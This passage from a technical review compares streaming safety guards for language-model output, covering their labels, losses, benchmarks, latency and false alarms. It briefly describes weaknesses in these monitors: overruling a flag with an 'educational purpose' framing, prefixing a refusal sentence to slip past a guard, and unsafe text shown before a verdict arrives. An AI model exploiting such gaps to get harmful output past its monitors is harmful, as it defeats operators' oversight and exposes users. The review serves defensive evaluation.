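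g = g_s + λ · c · g_s, where c = ⟨g_r, g_s⟩ / (‖g_s‖² + ε).

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. Both terms are multiples of g_s, so the update equals (1 + λc) · g_s. As the formula is written, the reasoning examples change the size of each step but not its direction. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the safety labels. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter guard produced these labels for a set of responses that included many answers to jailbreaks. Two of the four attacks in the test also appear in the training data, though the guard improved on the other two as well.

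The size of the gains is also uncertain because the baseline is clearly sensitive to the details of the test. In the main comparison with GPT-4o, the unmodified 8-billion-parameter guard has a needless refusal rate of 11.4 per cent and an attack success rate of 24.0 per cent. In a later test of larger guards, the same model's rates are 16.7 and 17.9 per cent. FreoStream lowers these to 6.9 and 7.9 per cent, which is an improvement over both baselines.

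The verifier's reasoning also takes time, because it may write up to 1,024 tokens before it decides. Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.3 milliseconds per step for a guard of this size, so 1,024 tokens would take 4.4 seconds. The generator keeps running while the verifier reasons, and at 9.8 milliseconds per token it would write about 450 more tokens in that time. The user can read that text before the second verdict arrives unless the display holds it back. Wang and colleagues measured total running time, which barely increased, and whether the final response was harmful, but neither measurement shows how much unsafe text appears during the wait.

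Another risk is that attackers can get a flag overruled by claiming an educational purpose, if the verifier trusts that claim. In StreamGuard's example of a corrected mistake, a user asks for a step-by-step guide to constructing a hypothetical fraud scenario for educational purposes. The fast guard flags the answer, and the verifier overrules it because the purpose is educational. That may well be right in this case, but attackers use the same framing.

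## Guards that judge the question instead of the answer, and how HaloGuard 2.0 tests for it

Most streaming guards receive the user's prompt along with the response, so they can learn to judge the prompt and make little use of the response. In Li and colleagues' FineHarm, nearly all the harmful responses answer harmful prompts, so a guard that judged only the prompt would get a passable score.

A guard that has learned to judge the question instead of the answer adds little to a filter that screens prompts before generation. It cuts off refusals and harmless explanations when the question sounds harmful, and it misses harmful answers to innocent-sounding questions.

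Full-response moderators show a mild version of the problem. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on responses with and without the prompt. Given a harmful prompt, the model wrongly classified 4 per cent of safe responses as harmful, compared with 1 per cent without the prompt. The prompt also helped it catch harmful responses. It classified the prompt as harmful but the harmful response as safe in 16 per cent of cases when it judged the response with the prompt, and in 26 per cent when it judged the response alone. Some of that help is legitimate context, but the prompt made a "harmful" verdict more likely for both safe and harmful responses.

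Lenin and colleagues found a much more severe case in their own guard, HaloGuard 2.0. The model has 0.8 billion parameters and comes from Astroware, a startup that mainly researches guard models.

### A corpus that gave the verdict away

Like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, HaloGuard 2.0 learns from responses organised around a written list of rules. The same three researchers wrote the list's 46 policies for an earlier guard that screens prompts (Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin, 2026, *HaloGuard 1.0*). Several language models with different amounts of safety training wrote 478,532 responses for the new guard. For each unsafe response, a judge model quoted the first passage that made it unsafe, and software located the quotation in the text to find the onset. The team excluded responses from training if two judges disagreed about them.

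Of the 144,721 unsafe responses, only 3,122 (2.2 per cent) had any safe text before the harm. Models with reduced safety training tend to start answering immediately. (The share also depends on where the judge's quotations begin. If they often included a harmless "Sure, here is how", the true share is higher.)

If the onset is the first token, a boundary label marks every token as unsafe. This was the case for 98 per cent of the unsafe responses in the corpus, so their labels were identical to inherited ones. The guard was therefore trained to classify these responses as unsafe after a single token, when almost all of its input was the prompt.

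A guard couldn't have scored perfectly from the prompt alone. The corpus has 264,059 responses to prompts from the harmful part of the list, and even if these include every unsafe response, 45 per cent of them are safe. Many of the safe ones are presumably refusals, which a guard can recognise from a few words. The prompt and the first sentence would then be enough to classify most responses correctly. An earlier version of the guard did miss harmful responses when an attacker put a single sentence of refusal in front of them.

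### Pairs that differ only in the answer

To measure the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs from prompts that don't appear in the training data. In each pair, one response turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe to the end. The guard passes only if it flags the unsafe response and leaves the safe one alone. These are the results for the base guard, which the team had trained only on the first corpus:

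| The guard flags | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe response | 13.9 |
| Both responses | 45.8 |
| Neither response | 40.4 |
| Only the safe response | 0 |

Tossing a coin for each response would get 25 per cent of the pairs right. The base guard flagged about 60 per cent of the unsafe responses and 46 per cent of the safe ones. If its two verdicts on each pair had been independent, it would have got about 32 per cent of pairs right. The verdicts clearly weren't independent, so most of them must have depended on something the two responses share.

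Lenin and colleagues also take the zero at the bottom of the table as a sign of the shortcut, arguing that a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. That inference is doubtful, because the guard gave the two responses different verdicts in 46 pairs and was right every time. It couldn't have done that from the prompt alone, so it did use the response, though the response seldom changed the verdict.

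The pairs also don't prove that the guard is reacting to the prompt. The two responses probably share much of their vocabulary, so a guard that reacts to topic words in the response would also give them the same verdict. The timing of the alarms is more informative. On the unsafe responses, the base guard's median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset, while the text was still harmless.

The team found more direct evidence when it ran an intermediate version on public benchmarks. Of that version's false positives, 37.4 per cent came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, its score was 0.59 on safe responses that it would go on to flag and 0.24 on other safe responses. One token rarely reveals much, so nearly all of that gap must come from the prompt. The prompt may have had less influence on the more than 60 per cent of false positives that came later.

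The test suits guards meant to recognise harm that is already present. Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard instead forecasts harm. If a prompt and the harmless opening of a response often lead to harmful text, a correct forecast is high for both responses in the pair, so StreamGuard could fail that pair even though it forecast correctly.

### Twins and constructed onsets

The remedy was a second corpus of 106,043 responses in matched pairs. If every prompt has one safe and one unsafe response, a guard can't tell from the prompt alone which is which. Where the unsafe response is harmful from its first token, a guard that uses only the prompt does best by scoring every token 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 2 (about 0.69) per token. To reduce the loss further, it has to use the response.

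The team started from the base guard's errors on its own development data and on six public benchmarks. They set aside errors that came from wrong benchmark labels or differences in policy, and sorted the rest by cause. Some were false alarms set off by the prompt, and others were false alarms at innocent uses of words, such as "coke" for the drink. The guard also had trouble with very short responses, refusals that turn into compliance, and everyday harms such as property crime. The team wrote examples of each kind of error and expanded them into new responses.

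HaloGuard 2.0 describes early attempts that failed. One relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe responses to match. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard had gone from treating whole topics as unsafe to treating them as safe.

In another attempt, Lenin and colleagues did use pairs, but different models wrote the safe and unsafe responses. Accuracy on the matched-pair test rose from 13.9 to 88 per cent, while the average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise which model had written a response. The same process produced the test pairs and the corrective data, so this may have helped only on that test. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that a guard has improved.

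In the final corpus, one model writes both responses to a prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. A separate judge model checks both labels before the pair is added. About half of the unsafe responses (51.2 per cent) begin with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The team generates the safe part and the harmful continuation separately, so it knows exactly where the harm begins. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, Zhao and colleagues had to estimate this position using a second model and rollouts from every prefix.

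When an onset is constructed, the two parts of the response may not join smoothly, and a guard could learn to detect the join, which ordinary responses don't have. The matched-pair test wouldn't reveal this, because its unsafe responses come from the same process.

### Extra weight at the onset, and an average of two models

The loss puts extra weight on tokens near the onset. For the labelled tokens of the responses it is

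L = Σₜ wₜ · CE(yₜ, pₜ) / Σₜ wₜ,

where CE is the cross-entropy between the label yₜ and the score pₜ. The weight wₜ is λ within 16 tokens of an onset that has safe text before it, and 1 everywhere else. In the second phase of training, λ is 3. Take a response of 300 tokens that turns harmful at token 101. The 33 tokens around the onset make up 11 per cent of the response but get 27 per cent of the weight. The team had used an even higher λ of 5 in the first phase, but only 3,122 responses had a change from safe to unsafe for it to act on.

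For the second phase, the team trained a copy of the base guard on the corrective corpus alone. In an early round, this corrective model averaged an F1 of 69.1 on the benchmarks, below the base guard's 72.8. Training a new guard on both corpora together gave 70.7. Lenin and colleagues explain that the corrective model had learned to read the response, but its scores were too close together for any single threshold to separate safe from unsafe responses as well as before.

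They solved this by averaging the two networks, weight by weight:

θ_released = ½ θ_base + ½ θ_corrective.

Averaging can work here because the corrective model started as a copy of the base guard, so corresponding weights still serve similar functions. The released guard kept much of the correction and recovered a usable range of scores.

### What the correction gained and what it cost

The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. False positives across all 12,347 benchmark responses fell from 1,465 to 912, or by 38 per cent. In this table, each arrow runs from the base guard to the released one, and the last column gives the F1 of Qwen's best streaming guard on these tests, the 4-billion-parameter version:

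| Benchmark | F1 | False positive rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | F1, Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.6 → 96.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.5 → 7.0 | 84.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 71.7 → 81.7 | 28.5 → 17.7 | 31.2 → 21.1 | 67.6 |
| BeaverTails | 72.3 → 83.0 | 26.0 → 18.3 | 32.5 → 19.4 | 86.0 |
| XSTest | 68.0 → 85.4 | 14.1 → 5.4 | 14.1 → 6.4 | 88.5 |
| Aegis2.0 | 74.1 → 83.5 | 27.7 → 27.0 | 23.9 → 7.9 | 83.1 |
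| WildGuardTest | 58.9 → 71.9 | 14.1 → 4.9 | 28.7 → 30.1 | 76.4 |

F1 rose most on XSTest and WildGuardTest, which contain many safe answers to alarming prompts. That fits the diagnosis, since a guard that judges the prompt should do worst on these answers. On WildGuardTest the gain came entirely from fewer false positives, and the released guard still misses 30 per cent of the harmful responses. On Aegis2.0 the correction hardly changed the false positive rate.

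HaloGuard's average is 2.6 points higher than Qwen's guard's, but the lead comes from HarmBench and SafeRLHF, where the base guard was already ahead before the correction. On XSTest and WildGuardTest, the base guard trailed Qwen's by 20.5 and 17.5 points, and the correction reduced these gaps to 3.1 and 4.5. Qwen's guard shows no comparable weakness on these two benchmarks, so the strength of the base guard's shortcut may be largely due to its first training corpus.

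The averaging that raised the benchmark scores made the guard worse at finding the onset. In an earlier round of training, Lenin and colleagues mixed the base guard and a corrective model in several proportions and measured what they call onset recall, presumably the share of late-turning responses that the guard catches where the harm begins. The equal average reached an onset recall of 47.6 per cent and an F1 of 81.0. The corrective model on its own reached 72.6 per cent, with an F1 of 76.3. (This was evidently a better corrective model than the one that scored 69.1.)

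Harmful responses in public collections are usually harmful from the start, so a guard can become much worse at finding late onsets without scoring lower on benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who care most about stopping early to use a mixture closer to the corrective model. They don't report a matched-pair score or an onset recall for the guard they released. If that guard resembles the earlier equal average, it misses the onset in about half of the responses that turn harmful partway.

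### Corrections drawn from the test sets

All these results come from Astroware, the company that built the guard. It has published the weights, so others can repeat the tests, but the six benchmarks were also used to develop the guard. Lenin and colleagues used them to find the errors that shaped the corrective data and to choose the two thresholds of the decision rule, then reported results on the same benchmarks.

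HaloGuard 2.0 checks how much its choice of thresholds raised its scores. It splits each benchmark in half, chooses the thresholds on one half, scores the guard on the other, and then swaps the halves. It repeats this with a second random split. The average F1 was 83.3 instead of 83.6, so choosing the thresholds on the same responses used for scoring added only about 0.3 points. A small gain is expected when fitting two numbers to thousands of responses.

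The check can't measure the effect of the corrective data, because the team had already used errors from both halves of each benchmark to design that data. The team screened out exact copies and near-duplicates of benchmark responses, but new examples modelled on a benchmark's hardest cases still prepare the guard for that benchmark. Some of the improvement surely carries over to other text, since innocent uses of "coke" are common. How much carries over is unknown, and the 2.6-point lead over Qwen's guard is small enough that this preparation alone could explain it. Setting aside half of each benchmark before looking at any errors would have given a much better estimate.

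The multilingual version raises a similar doubt. The team trained it on about a million responses in 17 languages. This data didn't mark where unsafe content begins, so every unsafe response counted as unsafe from its first token. They then corrected the guard with data based on its failures on PolyGuardPrompts, the same benchmark they use to report its results. Its F1 rose from 64.9 to 83.1, an even larger gain than in English. Most of the gain came from fewer misses, which fell from 1,531 to 360, while false positives fell by only about a quarter. Training a guard to stop flagging responses because of their prompts should mainly reduce false positives. Either the multilingual guard had a different problem, or a good part of the gain came from training on cases like those in the benchmark.

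### How often a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer

Judging the prompt would matter little if harmful prompts nearly always led to harmful responses. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, using about 6,000 prompts from four public collections. They gave every prompt to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each of the 41,944 responses complied with a malicious intent. Two people labelled 1,050 of the responses and agreed with Gemini on 95.4 and 92.6 per cent of them.

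The source collections label 53 per cent of the prompts as malicious, but only 3.7 per cent of the responses were harmful. At least 93 per cent of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, and 18 of those drew one from all seven. A guard that judges only the prompt gives all seven responses the same verdict, so it must be wrong about at least one response to each of the other 491 prompts.

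Mishra and colleagues emphasise that prompt labels and response labels agree on only 50.46 per cent of the pairs. The figure is less informative than it seems, because 47 per cent of the prompts are benign, so the labels would have agreed on about 47 per cent of the pairs even if every model had refused every request. About five-sixths of the malicious prompts are prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions and needn't ask for anything dangerous, so safe responses to them are unsurprising. The figures therefore probably exaggerate how often models respond safely to requests that really are harmful.

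The team also fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with complete responses, then tested each with and without the response. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. On this test, random guessing would score about 0.04 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
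| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

Four of the classifiers reach more than half of their final score from the prompt alone. That still isn't good enough for practical use, because more than half of the interactions these four flagged were safe, with thresholds chosen for prompts alone. Llama Guard 3 scores barely better than guessing when given only the prompt, but it has the highest score of the five when the response is included. The classifiers differ in too many other ways to show whether it does best because it relies less on the prompt. An empty response is also unlike anything in their fine-tuning data, which may have lowered Llama Guard 3's prompt-only score more than the others'.

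Mishra and colleagues then gave the classifiers only the first 10 per cent of each response, then the first 20 per cent, and so on. With 30 per cent, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95 per cent of their scores on complete responses, although the team hadn't trained them on partial text. Four of the five classifiers made most of their gain over the prompt alone with just the first 10 per cent.

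Ordinary classifiers did badly on prefixes in Li and colleagues' tests, but those tests counted a false alarm anywhere in a response as a failure, whereas Mishra's team scored each length separately. Mishra's team also didn't run a monitor that stops responses, so there are no figures for needless stops or for harmful text that users would have seen. A working monitor also couldn't identify the 30 per cent point, because the length of a response isn't known until it ends.

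The early signal may come mostly from how responses begin. In the paper's opening example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model starts by saying it can't help, while the other starts with "Sure!" and a list of steps, so a few words are enough to tell the responses apart. The first few words wouldn't help with the responses in Lenin and colleagues' matched pairs that turn harmful late. Mishra's team didn't record where the harm begins, so its results can't show how the classifiers would handle such responses.

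## Reading the generator's internal states

A separate guard runs its own language model on every response, even though the generator has just processed the same words. Some developers avoid this repeated processing by training a small classifier on internal states that the generator already computes as it writes, as Anthropic does with its probe.

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, every layer computes a vector called a hidden state and passes it to the next layer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, this vector typically has about 4,000 entries. The model turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The hidden state at each token can carry information about the prompt and everything written so far, which a guard needs to score risk.

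The simplest classifier computes

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b),

where hₜ is the hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This takes about 4,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for the generator's own step. Even a classifier with 20 million parameters adds only a quarter of one per cent to the arithmetic, while a separate guard as large as the generator would double it.

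The generator computes hₜ only when it processes token t to produce token t+1, so a display that waits for the score runs one step behind. *ADTGuard* withholds each token until it has scored that token. This raised the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds, because the generator had to run once more before the guard could score it.

The classifier needs little computation, but it fits only one model. Another generator may have vectors of a different length, and even if the length is the same, each entry will mean something else. Someone has to refit the guard whenever the operator replaces the generator, and at least retest it after a smaller update. The operator also needs access to the hidden states, so a company that rents a model over the internet and receives only text can't use such a guard.

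### Kelp and the generator's own responses

Kelp, from a team at Alibaba, has 20 million parameters and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It compresses each hidden state and uses it to update a memory, s. Leaving out a small correction term, the update is

sₜ = (1 − zₜ) · sₜ₋₁ + zₜ · ŝₜ,

where ŝₜ is a proposed new memory and zₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to accept. If an entry of the memory is 0.2 and the proposal is 0.9, the new value is 0.27 with z = 0.1 and 0.76 with z = 0.8. Kelp computes z from the current token and the old memory, so strong evidence can change the memory quickly and weak evidence slowly. The correction term is supposed to anticipate rising risk, but in use it adds only 1/2048 of the latest change, so it can hardly matter.

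Kelp's training data had labels only for whole responses. Kelp was trained to score the first ten tokens of every response as safe and the last ten according to the response's label. For the tokens in between, the loss penalises changes in the score, especially decreases. This has a similar effect to training on boundary labels, except that the guard has to find the boundary itself.

The assumption that an unsafe response begins safely fits some generators better than others. In *Kelp*, a language model searched for the first harmful word and found it among the first ten words in only 1.25 per cent of samples. In Lenin and colleagues' first corpus, 98 per cent of the unsafe responses counted as harmful from the first token.

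The Alibaba team also built StreamGuardBench, because the usual test collections contain responses from older models rather than from the model the guard will protect. The team gave prompts from four collections to ten open models, five of which also accept images, and collected 268,000 prompt-response pairs. Another language model, Kimi-K2, labelled most of the responses as harmful or benign, but the benchmark doesn't mark where in a response the harm begins.

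These are F1 scores on Qwen3-8B's responses, where a single alarm anywhere counts as a flag:

| | WildGuard prompts | S-Eval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 56.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained on the benchmark | 88.8 | 79.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2, as released | 63.5 | 65.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2, retrained on the benchmark | 79.8 | 88.1 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the benchmark | 76.6 | 87.6 |
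| Kelp | 83.3 | 92.5 |

Retraining raised the two large guards' scores by 16 to 34 points, so most of Kelp's lead over the released versions comes from the training data. But retraining on the benchmark also teaches a guard the benchmark's prompts and its definition of harm. To separate these effects, the team trained Kelp on other models' responses to the same prompts, while still reading the hidden states of the model it would guard. The results were close to those from the model's own responses. For Qwen3-8B, responses from its larger sibling Qwen3-14B did nearly as well, while responses from Llama 3.1 did notably worse, especially at raising alarms during the response. Mixing responses from all the other models narrowed the gap. So training on the generator's own text helps, but probably less than training on the right prompts and labels. An operator with a new generator could start with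 existing responses and collect the new model's own later.

*Kelp* reports an average F1 15.61 points above the state of the art, which here means the best earlier classifier that reads hidden states. On the two image collections, that classifier scores 71.0 and 74.6, exactly what a guard would score by flagging every response. RoBERTa, a 2019 text classifier with 125 million parameters, trails Kelp by only 4.1 points, although it could read no more than 512 tokens. Hidden states seem to help, but much less than the 15.61-point lead suggests.

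For false alarms, the best evidence is a test on Li and colleagues' FineHarm. There Kelp flagged 3.6 per cent of benign responses and missed 0.9 per cent of harmful ones, compared with 2.3 and 2.8 per cent for their Streaming Content Monitor. Kelp stops at a single high score and the monitor needs four, which may explain much of the difference. (Other models wrote FineHarm's responses, so in this test Kelp needed a complete run of Qwen2.5-7B just to obtain hidden states.)

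Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token when Qwen3-8B wrote 1,024 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt, or 1.9 per cent of the total time.

### How ADTGuard refines its own labels

ADTGuard's developers also had only labels for whole responses. They didn't want to assume that every response starts safely, so they let the guard's own scores reshape the labels over five rounds of training. Safe responses keep the label 0 throughout. For an unsafe response, the procedure is:

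1. In the first round, every token gets the inherited label, 1.
2. During each round, the software saves the guard's score for every token.
3. Before the next round, it finds each place where the score rose from one token to the next and ignores the falls. It divides each rise by the sum of all the rises, which gives that token's share of the total.
4. It adds up the shares from left to right. The result, cₜ, climbs to 1 by the end of the response.
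5. The new label is qₜ = β + (1 − β) · cₜ. The developers set β to 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0 in the five rounds, so the inherited label gradually loses its influence.

Suppose the guard scores five tokens of an unsafe response as in the first row. To keep the example short, the scores stay the same in every round:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved score | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
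| Share of the total rise | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Label with β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Label with β = 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

This can work because openings that occur in both safe and unsafe responses get intermediate scores under the inherited label. The score rises where the text starts to resemble only unsafe responses, and the procedure moves the label's rise to that point. In one training example, the average label in the first quarter of the response fell from 1 to 0.06 over the five rounds.

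The procedure can't distinguish a justified rise in the score from a spurious one. If the score jumps at an alarming but harmless word, the next label jumps there too. If the prompt has already made the guard's score high, there is no informative rise to find. The developers had no human-marked onsets to compare with the refined labels, and they don't claim to have recovered the true onsets.

They tested the refinement on 467 safe and 533 unsafe responses to S-Eval prompts. With inherited labels throughout, the guard flagged 137 of the safe responses (29 per cent) and missed 10 of the unsafe ones (1.9 per cent). With refined labels, it flagged 38 (8 per cent) and missed 31 (5.8 per cent), and F1 rose from 87.7 to 93.6. Both guards used a threshold of 0.5. Because refinement lowers many labels, a higher threshold might have given the guard with inherited labels part of the same benefit.

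ADTGuard's other innovation is to choose which layers to read. At each token, a small network called the router uses the prompt and the response so far to pick four layers. One module combines their hidden states from the lowest layer to the highest, and another tracks the evidence over time. The generator computes all its layers regardless, so reading just four saves computation only in the guard. Layers 20 to 22 accounted for 73 per cent of the picks. The router on its own raised F1 by 0.04 points and the two modules by another 1.4, while the refined labels added 6.1.

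*ADTGuard* compares its guard with separate moderators that the developers retrained on the same five collections. ADTGuard's average F1 was 85.5, compared with 85.0 for Qwen's 8-billion-parameter streaming guard. ADTGuard led on four collections but trailed by 4.4 points on WildGuard's original responses. It also beat Kelp by a wide margin, though the Kelp baseline looks doubtful. Kelp scored 60.1 in this rerun on the WildGuard prompts of StreamGuardBench, but 83.3 in its own paper. It also did better with hidden states from Llama (73.0) than with those from a base version of Qwen3-8B, even though the chat version of Qwen3-8B had written the responses.

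These F1 scores also don't show whether a guard stops a response too late. In one of the developers' examples, a user asks for euphemisms that ridicule someone's weight. ADTGuard withholds the response from token 105 onward, after the user has read four taunts. The guard adds 2.33 milliseconds per token, or 12.4 per cent of the total time. Its delay per token is more than five times Kelp's, though the two were timed on different hardware.

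### NExT-Guard and single words

Fang and colleagues' NExT-Guard uses a sparse autoencoder instead of training a new classifier on hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary. Single entries of a hidden state are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many concepts, but features often correspond to something recognisable, such as violence or privacy.

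The autoencoder computes how strongly each feature is active, keeps the k largest activations z and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the hidden state as

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the pattern for feature j and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ, without any safety labels. Researchers have published such autoencoders for several open models, so a guard's developer may not have to train one.

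Fang and colleagues then need a collection of complete exchanges with safe or unsafe labels. For each feature they take its highest activation in every exchange and compute

sⱼ = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (standard deviation in unsafe + standard deviation in safe).

A feature whose peaks average 3.0 in unsafe exchanges and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, gets a score of (3.0 − 0.5)/(1.5 + 0.5) = 1.25. The method keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. During generation, the risk at each token is the sum of these features' activations, each multiplied by its score, and the system stops when the sum exceeds a threshold. The method is "training-free" in that it fits no new network, but it still uses labels on whole exchanges to select the features.

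Fang and colleagues suspect that guards trained on token labels overfit to individual words. Their main evidence is the early stops by the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen's guard on 300 hand-marked responses. The distribution of NExT-Guard's stopping points on the same responses was similar to that of the human marks, but a guard that stopped too early on some responses and too late on others could match that distribution just as well. Fang and colleagues also show examples in which Qwen's guard flags the response too early even without the prompt. The words of the response must be responsible in those cases, but the examples are few and hand-picked.

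A guard that is sensitive to words should raise false alarms on harmless text about alarming subjects, and NExT-Guard raised many in an outside test. *PGuard* (2026), which presents another guard from Alibaba, reports that NExT-Guard flagged 58 per cent of safe responses on XSTest and 30 per cent on OR-Bench, while Qwen's streaming guard flagged less than 1 per cent on each. The PGuard team found no official settings for NExT-Guard and set the threshold itself, so a better threshold might have reduced the false alarms. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that avoiding token labels solves the problem.

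NExT-Guard's own F1 results depend heavily on one dataset. It averaged 84.3 on responses, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming guard, but it led by 25 points on SafeRLHF, trailed by 3.4 on BeaverTails and tied on Aegis2.0. The order on SafeRLHF was reversed in the PGuard team's test, where NExT-Guard scored 80.0 and Qwen's guard scored 93.0.

For their main results, Fang and colleagues read the hidden states of Qwen's full-response moderator, a separate model with 8 billion parameters. Running this second model gives up the saving in computation. They also tried the ordinary Qwen3-8B and report F1 scores between 80 and 85 with features from its middle and late layers. They do not report the added time per token. *PGuard* puts the serving overhead of earlier guards that use the generator's own signals, apparently including NExT-Guard, at 4 to 18 per cent.

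### One token's path through PGuard

Speed measurements on a single conversation say little about a busy service, where one graphics processor writes many responses at once. PGuard runs inside SGLang, an open-source program that schedules such work. Suppose the generator has just picked "flask" as the 20th token of a response:

1. SGLang feeds "flask" back into the generator together with the newest tokens of other conversations.
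2. At several chosen layers, PGuard copies the hidden state for "flask". It computes a weight for each layer, which can differ from token to token, and uses the weights to combine the layers.
3. PGuard fetches the memory it keeps for this conversation and updates it. One version keeps moving averages of the hidden states over several lengths of text, and another has a gated memory like Kelp's. A third version has no memory and skips this step.
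4. Nine small classifiers compute probabilities for the various kinds of risk. If PGuard reports every ten tokens, as in its accuracy tests, it does this at token 20 and next at token 30. It still updates the memory at the tokens in between.
5. The same run of the generator produces token 21. SGLang copies the scores in the background, so the generator doesn't wait for them, and attaches them to its output.
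6. The application compares each score with the threshold for that kind of risk, then reports the text, interrupts the response or steers it elsewhere.

A harmful word at token 21 may therefore go unscored until token 30. The developers consider this delay acceptable because harm usually develops over a phrase or a passage.

Skipping scores and moving work into the background reduced the delay considerably. Across three generators with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the version without memory increased the time per token by at most 1.8 per cent, the one with moving averages by at most 2.4 per cent, and the one with a gated memory by at most 3.1 per cent. If a generator needs 20 milliseconds per token, 2 per cent is 0.4 milliseconds, about the same delay as Kelp adds.

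On eight collections of labelled responses, the gated version averaged an F1 of 86.0 with hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 83.0 for Qwen's streaming guard and 86.6 for its full-response moderator. The lead over the streaming guard comes entirely from S-Eval, without which both average about 86. The gated version did no better with a larger generator, averaging 85.7 with the 122-billion-parameter model.

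PGuard raises more false alarms than Qwen's guard. These are the shares of harmless responses that each guard flagged, in per cent:

| | XSTest | OR-Bench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | 6.3 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| PGuard without memory, Qwen3.5-9B | 2.2 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| PGuard with gated memory, Qwen3.5-9B | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

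(Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.6 per cent for Qwen's guard on XSTest, so the two teams must have used different responses or settings.)

To measure how early PGuard flags unsafe responses, its developers replayed the ones it had detected and scored them at every token. It flagged 86.3 per cent of them within the first tenth of the response and 92.3 per cent within the first fifth. These percentages exclude unsafe responses that it never flagged. If it detected 80 per cent of unsafe responses, for example, it would flag 69 per cent of all unsafe responses within the first tenth.

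As with the Streaming Content Monitor, the developers didn't compare the positions of these flags with where the harm began. In a 400-token response, a flag within the first tenth comes by token 40, which could be before any harm, as it begins, or after 30 tokens of harmful instructions. The prompt may also explain some early flags, because the gated version's memory starts from a summary of it.

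PGuard's scores are persistent as well. With moving averages, about 93 per cent of flagged responses scored above 0.5 for 50 consecutive tokens, compared with 60 to 69 per cent without memory. The averaging itself causes some of this persistence. With an averaging length of ten tokens, new text takes about seven tokens to account for half of the score, so the score can't drop quickly even when the text turns harmless.

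### Handing flagged text to a slower guard

PGuard can also be the first stage of a cascade like Anthropic's, followed by a larger guard that reasons before giving a verdict. The system blocks a response only if both guards flag it, as in Wang and colleagues' FreoStream.

The PGuard team tested this arrangement with jailbreak prompts from S-Eval and new responses from Qwen3.5-Flash, the model whose hidden states PGuard read. The average score rose from 95.2 with PGuard alone to 96.7 with the second guard. All of the gain came from precision, because the second guard, like FreoStream's verifier, can only cancel stops. An operator could lower PGuard's thresholds to let fewer harmful responses through, but the slower second guard would then have more stops to check.

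PGuard flagged 0.215 per cent of responses to Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions. The slower guard then reviewed the flagged responses, and the system blocked 0.056 per cent of the total, presumably all false alarms. *PGuard* concludes that this arrangement avoids about 99.8 per cent of the calls to the slower guard.

The saving will be smaller in most products, because Alpaca contains little that looks suspicious. On real conversations from WildChat, the PGuard versions in the table above flagged around 5 per cent of responses, so using them as a first filter would still avoid about 95 per cent of calls to the slower guard.

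## Checking text before it is shown in SentGuard and commercial filters

PGuard's developers accept a gap of up to ten tokens between scores, so harmful words can reach the screen before they are scored if text is shown immediately. SentGuard, from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also checks about every ten tokens, but it holds back each piece of text until that piece passes the check.

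### The loop in SentGuard

The software collects the generator's tokens in a hidden buffer. When a piece is complete, the guard checks the prompt and the whole response so far while the generator writes the next piece. If the guard classifies the text as safe, the software shows the piece. Otherwise, the software stops the response or has the generator revise it.

*SentGuard* calls the pieces sentences, but many are only clauses because the software cuts the text at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. It splits "Sure, here is how to pick a lock." into two pieces, the first of which is a single word. It makes no exception for decimals or web addresses, so it splits "heat it to 3.5 degrees" after "3." A long list without punctuation stays in the buffer until the next mark or the end of the response.

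The guard is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes its verdict as text. It first writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", so the software can act at once. It then adds the risk level, the kind of harm and what the response is doing, such as refusing or warning. The streaming tests count "uncertain" as unsafe.

### Training on prefixes around the onset

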